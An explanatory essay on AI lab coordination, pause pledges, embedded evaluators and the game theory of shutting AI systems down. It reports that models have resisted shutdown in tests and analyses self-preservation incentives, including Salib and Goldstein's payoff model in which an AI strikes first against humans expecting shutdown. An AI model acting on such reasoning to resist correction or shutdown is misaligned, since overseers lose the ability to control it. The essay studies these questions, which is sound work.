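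Anthropic's latest delay came nine months after it withdrew its pledge to pause. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that pretraining, the first stage of building a model, would start in January instead of November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wanted to improve security and alignment and would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory. A developer can evidently delay training without a published promise to do so. But without one, Anthropic could also have started on time, or can start in January, without explaining why a stated condition no longer applies.

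### Why it is hard to stop alone

A company loses the most by stopping when its rivals carry on. Suppose companies A and B are both developing models that they cannot yet make safe. The table gives invented payoffs, with A's first in each cell.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A continues | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each company prefers to stop if the other stops, because both then have time to make their models safe. If the other continues, each prefers to continue, because a company that stops alone loses business and the world still gets a dangerous model. If company A thinks company B will stop with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 4*p* from stopping and 2 + *p* from continuing, so it stops only if *p* is above two-thirds.

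An unconditional promise by A solves the problem if B believes it, because B then does better by stopping too. But if B continues, A loses 2 by keeping its promise, so A will keep it only if it would lose more than that in trust, staff or business by breaking it. Anthropic's explanation for version 3.0 suggests that the company expected to end up in the top-right cell.

A conditional promise, "we will stop if you do", removes that risk. If B agrees, both companies get 4. If B refuses, both continue and get 2, as they would have without the offer. Neither company loses by agreeing, provided each can see what the other does.

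Checking whether a developer has stopped is hard because training happens in private data centres. Suppose developer B might claim to have stopped but continue secretly, and outside inspectors have a 75 per cent chance of finding out early enough for developer A to resume work and get 2 instead of 0. With these inspections, A needs to be only one-third sure that B will really stop before it stops its own work.

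Inspection also helps when the temptation to cheat is stronger. If continuing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, each company would rather break an agreement than keep it without inspection. With the same chance of discovery, cheating would be worth 2.75 on average (0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 2), which is less than the 4 from stopping honestly.

A clause in OpenAI's policy allows the company to lower its safeguards, but only after rigorously confirming that another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must also announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and remain more protective than the rival. Without access to the rival's safeguards, it would find it hard to establish that most of these conditions were met.

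### Embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up. As a first step, he proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. The evaluators would examine training as well as finished models, report incidents and check whether the company was doing what it claimed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that joint standards would work better with "the verifiability provided by permanent embedded evaluators". Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

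By mid-October, six employees of METR, a non-profit evaluator, had office space and company hardware at Anthropic. They could see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. The company can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly challenge them without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

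These terms are better than a company's word, but they leave problems for a mutual stop. The companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI had also sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. OpenAI can learn what Anthropic is doing through METR's presence there, but Anthropic needs equally good information about OpenAI. The reports must also be quick, since a finding that arrives two months late cannot protect a company during a six-week pause.

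METR has already shown that evaluators can measure a company's pace. This autumn it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A rival could use such an estimate to judge whether Anthropic had slowed down, but without an agreement to stop, it could also take the estimate as a reason to speed up.

The companies also need to agree on when to stop. On 30 November OpenAI proposed common capability thresholds that developers would cross only after demonstrating adequate safeguards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist,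 Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. According to InfoCom, outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, and the proposal leaves open how the thresholds would be enforced. Embedded evaluators could partly address these problems by running the same tests at each company.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for a slowdown. A leading company may gain from a pause that preserves its position, which is a reason for outsiders to help set the thresholds, but the danger could still be real.

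Amodei now wants legislation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that he proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before any company uses a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic has voluntarily begun a 14-day wait. The difference gives some idea of how much more caution a company may accept when its competitors face the same rule.

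Neither proposal settles what happens if a developer outside the agreement continues. Amodei says American companies' models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A verified pause by American laboratories could use up that lead, so his plan also calls for coordination with China.

### Who punishes a retreat

Dropping the pledge did no visible damage to Anthropic's business. Nine months later, in November, the company raised $81 billion in the largest stock-market flotation on record. Some customers may have left over the change, but rapid growth would hide their departure.

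Staff could be a more demanding audience, because AI companies compete hard for researchers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that rivals became more interested in those practices when candidates told them so. This account comes from an interested party and describes rewards for good conduct. It does not show that anyone left Anthropic, or refused to join, because of version 3.0.

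Investors have not clearly punished caution either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the six-week delay. This is weak evidence, because it covers one day's trading less than two weeks after the shares were first listed. OpenAI also says its own September pause hurt it competitively. Still, the rise in Anthropic's shares gives companies less reason to assume that every delay will frighten shareholders.

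The clearest way to penalize a developer for breaking its public promises is through the law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Fortune (2026) reported that in February the Midas Project, a campaign group, accused OpenAI of breaking this law by failing to follow its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The accusation is not a court finding, but the group could make it only because OpenAI had published its rules.

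SB 53 also lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. A company is therefore more likely to face penalties for secretly breaking a promise than for openly weakening it, and a cautious lawyer has a reason to recommend weaker promises. Anthropic addresses such laws partly through a separate compliance document, so dropping a pledge from its main policy may not change its legal duties.

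### The case for a weaker pledge

Anthropic could have left its old pledge in place and defined the safeguards for future models so loosely that it could always meet them. It rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose. Admitting that it might not stop alone was more honest, which matters because other companies and governments may rely on such promises. In the two-company game, B does worst if it trusts A's promise and stops while A secretly continues. A government that believes a company will stop itself may also delay legislation.

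A strong pledge can still be useful even if outsiders doubt it. Anthropic says its original policy pushed staff to develop better safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, which it activated in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version. Suppose a strong pledge has a 40 per cent chance of producing safeguards worth 10, while a modest one has a 90 per cent chance of producing safeguards worth 4. The strong pledge is slightly better on average, at 4.0 against 3.6. The comparison changes if the company repeatedly backs down and staff learn that they can ignore the deadline.

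A company that fears stopping alone could keep the strong pledge but make it conditional on its rivals doing the same. Anthropic has published the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs. It could promise to adopt them, and to pause if it fell short, once named rivals accepted the same terms and evaluators confirmed that those rivals were complying. If the rivals refused, Anthropic would have given up nothing, and the public would know which companies had refused.

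## Telling an AI system when it can be shut down

Laws and company policies on shutdown mostly address developers, but the conditions they state may also affect how an AI system behaves. A model can learn these conditions from its instructions or from public documents in its training data. Models have resisted shutdown in some tests, and knowing the conditions could make a system more or less likely to resist, depending largely on whether its goals match those of the people in charge of it.

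### The off-switch game

A machine can have a reason to stay on even without a survival instinct. For example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't do so once someone switches it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* how to design a robot without this incentive.

"The Off-Switch Game" imagines a robot that wants whatever is best for a particular human but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

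Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −10. The human can tell which, but the robot can't.

| Robot's choice | Result if the action is good | Result if the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Defer to a human who errs with probability *q* | 10(1 − *q*) on average | −10*q* on average | 7 − 10*q* |

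Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational human than by acting on its own. It does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the human will block the action if it is bad.

Real people make mistakes, and in this example deferring is better than acting only if *q* is below 0.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

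The more confident the robot is that its action is good, the more reliable a human must be for the robot to defer to them. The robot in the table would be wrong 30 per cent of the time if it always acted, so it defers only to someone who is wrong less often than that. If it were 95 per cent sure that the action was good, it would defer only to a human who was wrong less than 5 per cent of the time.

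### How published conditions could help

Without agreed conditions for shutdown, an operator may have to decide within minutes whether an alarm is serious. If she errs 35 per cent of the time, deferring to her is worth 3.5, and the robot does better by acting. The developer could write the conditions in advance, test them on past incidents and train operators to apply them. If that cut errors to 10 per cent, deferring would be worth 6. The robot also needs evidence that the operators have become more reliable, which is a reason to give it both the conditions and the record of how people have applied them.

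Only needless shutdowns can make deferring to the human worse for the robot than acting at once. If the human wrongly stops good actions with probability *s* and wrongly allows bad ones with probability *m*, deferring is worth 7 − 7*s* − 3*m*. If the human allowed every bad action but never stopped a good one, deferring would still be worth 4, the same as acting at once. A limit, "we will switch you off only if T", is meant to prevent needless shutdowns. A promise, "we will switch you off whenever T", is meant to catch more of the bad actions. Catching more of them makes deferring more valuable but can't by itself make up for frequent needless shutdowns.

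An operator's predictability alone does not make deferring to her worthwhile. An operator might announce that she will switch the robot off every other day, whatever it is doing. The robot would know what to expect, but her decisions would not depend on whether its actions were good. Deferring to her would be worth 2 on average, half as much as acting.

A precise shutdown condition could even weaken a robot's reason to defer to a human. If the robot can apply the published test itself and is right 95 per cent of the time, it gains by deferring only if the human errs less than 5 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their game, in which the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

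### Objections to the game

The result depends on the robot being designed to do what is best for the human, and the game does not show how to build such a robot. Ryan Carey argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that programming errors can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. For example, if the programmers leave the human's real goal out of the goals the robot considers, the robot may become confident that she has a different goal and conclude that her command is a mistake.

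A similar objection is that the robot defers to people only while it can still learn from them what they want. Once it has learned all it can, it will act on its best estimate of what they want, even if that estimate is wrong and they are telling it to stop. The website Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises the original calculations for relying on unrealistic assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the pattern of human mistakes. It solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes, and in this solution the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. This objection is less serious than the other two because it concerns the calculations more than the idea.

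Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot less sure than the evidence warrants is also less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

The incentive to defer can disappear if the robot has goals of its own. Suppose the action is worth 10 to the robot whether or not it is good for the human. The robot gets 10 if it acts at once, but an average of 7 if it defers to a human who never makes mistakes, because she stops it 30 per cent of the time. Better human judgement would not restore the incentive, since the robot loses out every time a human correctly stops it.

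### A reason to strike first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider AI systems that have their own goals and can plan strategically. These systems are powerful enough to have some chance of escaping human control, but not so powerful that they could fight humans without risk.

The owner of an AI system has a reason to replace it even if its goals are only partly wrong, because a system that shares 80 per cent of the owner's goals is worth more than one that shares 40 per cent. The law lets owners delete their software, and the authorities would probably help an owner whose system resisted. The system can therefore expect humans to shut it down or retrain it however well it behaves, which gives it a reason to disable them first.

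Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with invented payoffs. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell, and a human "attack" includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Threatening the AI with further punishment does not help, because a system that already expects permanent shutdown has nothing more to lose.

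A credible limit on shutdown gives the system more to lose by misbehaving. Suppose the system loses 100 units of value if it is shut down and gains 20 by misbehaving, and people always shut down a system that misbehaves. If it expects a 90 per cent chance of shutdown even when it behaves well, misbehaving raises its expected loss by only 10, less than the 20 it gains, so it does better by misbehaving. If a limit reduces that chance to 10 per cent, misbehaving raises its expected loss by 90, so it does better by behaving well.

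Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough on its own. In their example, humans respect the right but still make the AI work mostly for them. The AI gets a payoff of 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting back. Humans get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

This arrangement is fragile. It works only because there is 5,000 to divide. If there were 3,999, humans could not give the AI more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000. Humans might also withdraw the right, since respecting it means giving something up. If they expected the AI to grow stronger, they would have a further reason to act against it while they still could. An AI that foresaw this would have the same reason to strike first as before.

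Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. In their model, each side gains 3 from every exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. They cite evidence that trade discourages violence between people, but an AI system might respond differently. In one experiment they cite, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

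The calculation also depends on trade continuing for a long time. If humans have a fixed chance of shutting the system down after each exchange, its expected gain from trading is 3 divided by that chance. Attacking is still better at 0.1 per cent, where the expected gain from trading is 3,000, but trading is better at 0.05 per cent, where it is 6,000. Even a system with the right to trade would therefore need a credible assurance that humans would rarely shut it down without cause. The right to sue is meant to provide some of that assurance.

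Two sides may fight even when both would gain more from peace, because each may attack if it expects the other to. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to the AI and the other payoffs stay the same, it does better by trading only if it thinks humans are more than 50 per cent likely to keep the peace. When Sir John Kerr dismissed Gough Whitlam without warning in 1975, he had a similar fear that Whitlam would have him removed first. Salib and Goldstein think a public law granting AI rights could reduce an AI's fear of being attacked first by signalling that humans intend to cooperate.

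### Limits that protect a dangerous system

The most serious objection is that a limit on shutdown may protect a system that people ought to switch off. If the law required proof of serious harm before a shutdown, a dangerous system could keep running while investigators gathered evidence. It could also use that time, and any money it earned, to become more powerful.

Salib and Goldstein accept that rights might prevent a conflict that humans had some chance of winning, only for the AI to attack later, when it no longer had anything to fear from humans or to gain from trading with them. They reply that an early conflict is almost certain without rights, so rights would at least delay it. But that near-certainty follows from the payoffs they chose. They acknowledge that humans and AI systems might instead each prefer peace as long as the other keeps it. Rights would then prevent fewer conflicts,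 and the risk of protecting a dangerous system would be a stronger reason against them.

Whether a limit on shutdown makes people safer depends on how much it lowers the risk that a system strikes first and how much it raises the risk that people fail to stop a dangerous system in time. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first risk falls from 4 to 2 per cent. If the second rises from 1 to 5 per cent, the combined risk rises from 5 to 7 per cent. If the second rises only to 2 per cent, the combined risk falls to 4 per cent. Nobody has reliable estimates of either effect.

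Salib and Goldstein would reduce the danger by attaching duties to the rights. For example, an AI system would have to disclose information to regulators and could not improve its own capabilities without human oversight. They would not give it a right to copy itself or a general right to privacy. They also want people to keep some means of shutting systems down, because even an off switch that works only sometimes makes an attack riskier for the system. The threat of shutdown can discourage an attack if the system expects to be shut down only for misconduct, but it can provoke one if the system expects to be shut down however it behaves.

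The case for rights is weak for systems that people can reliably control, which is how Salib and Goldstein classify today's AI. Such a system gains nothing by attacking, so giving it rights would do little to reduce the danger. A developer that gave up its power to stop the system immediately would be taking an unnecessary risk.

A compromise would be to restrict permanent deletion but not temporary suspension. Operators could then stop a model on suspicion and investigate afterwards, and a mistaken shutdown would do the model less harm. This would help only if the model could still achieve its goals after the suspension. A month's suspension would prevent it from finishing a task due this week, just as deletion would.

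### Anthropic's promises about retired models

Anthropic has promised to preserve its models, but it can still switch them off. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, it said it would keep the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of any model it used significantly within the company from then on, for at least as long as the company existed. Keeping the weights would let Anthropic run a model again later.

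The company also promised to interview each model when retiring it and record any preferences it expresses, particularly about future models. It did not promise to act on them. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who would miss it. Anthropic then standardised the interviews and published guidance for those users.

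One reason Anthropic gave was safety: it hoped models would resist retirement less if they found it less troubling. It also wanted to help users who were attached to older models and researchers who wanted to study them. Its most speculative reason was that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. It still retires models because the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in proportion to their number.

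The promise to keep the weights avoids part of the credibility problem that Salib and Goldstein describe, because Anthropic has little to gain by breaking what it called a "small and low-cost first step". But a model that can learn about this promise can also learn that Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause training in February 2026. The promise may also have little effect on a model whose goals depend on continuing to run. Anthropic said it was exploring ways to give past models some means of pursuing their interests, which would be closer to what Salib and Goldstein propose.

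Anthropic also publishes the earliest date on which it expects to retire each model. For Claude Opus 4.6, for example, *Model deprecations* gives 5 February 2027. Anthropic calls these dates tentative, and they concern routine retirement. They could not prevent a legal shutdown order like the one that made Anthropic disable two models in June 2026.

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic kept the model available to paying users and gave it a newsletter after it expressed interest in sharing its reflections. Anthropic reviews the newsletter's essays before posting them but does not edit them. The company has not promised other models the same treatment.

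In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the original commitments for going beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies. The Decoder's report on the Opus 3 newsletter had a more sceptical headline, *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*.

There is little evidence on whether the commitments have made models more willing to accept shutdown. Anthropic's update on Opus 3 reports no measurement of this, and the company warns that a model's answers in an interview may depend on the context and on how much it trusts the company.

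The most relevant later evidence comes from Anima Labs, a research group that objects to how AI companies retire models. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Fiora Starlight (2026) reports that newer models in the group's data are significantly less averse to their own retirement than older ones. The essay is unfinished, and the group's founders did not review it before she published it.

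The trend would fit Anthropic's hopes, but the company has also said that training models to respond more positively to retirement is part of the solution. That training could change what newer models say even if the commitments had no effect. Fiora Starlight suspects instead that the models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company in ways that harm them. In either case, what a model says about retirement may not predict what it would do.

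A better test would use the same model throughout, so that differences in training could not explain the result. Researchers could describe the commitments accurately to the model in some trials and omit them in others, then compare how often it accepted shutdown. They could also vary the conditions for shutdown, to see whether the model cooperated more when the power to switch it off was clearly limited than when it was unrestricted.
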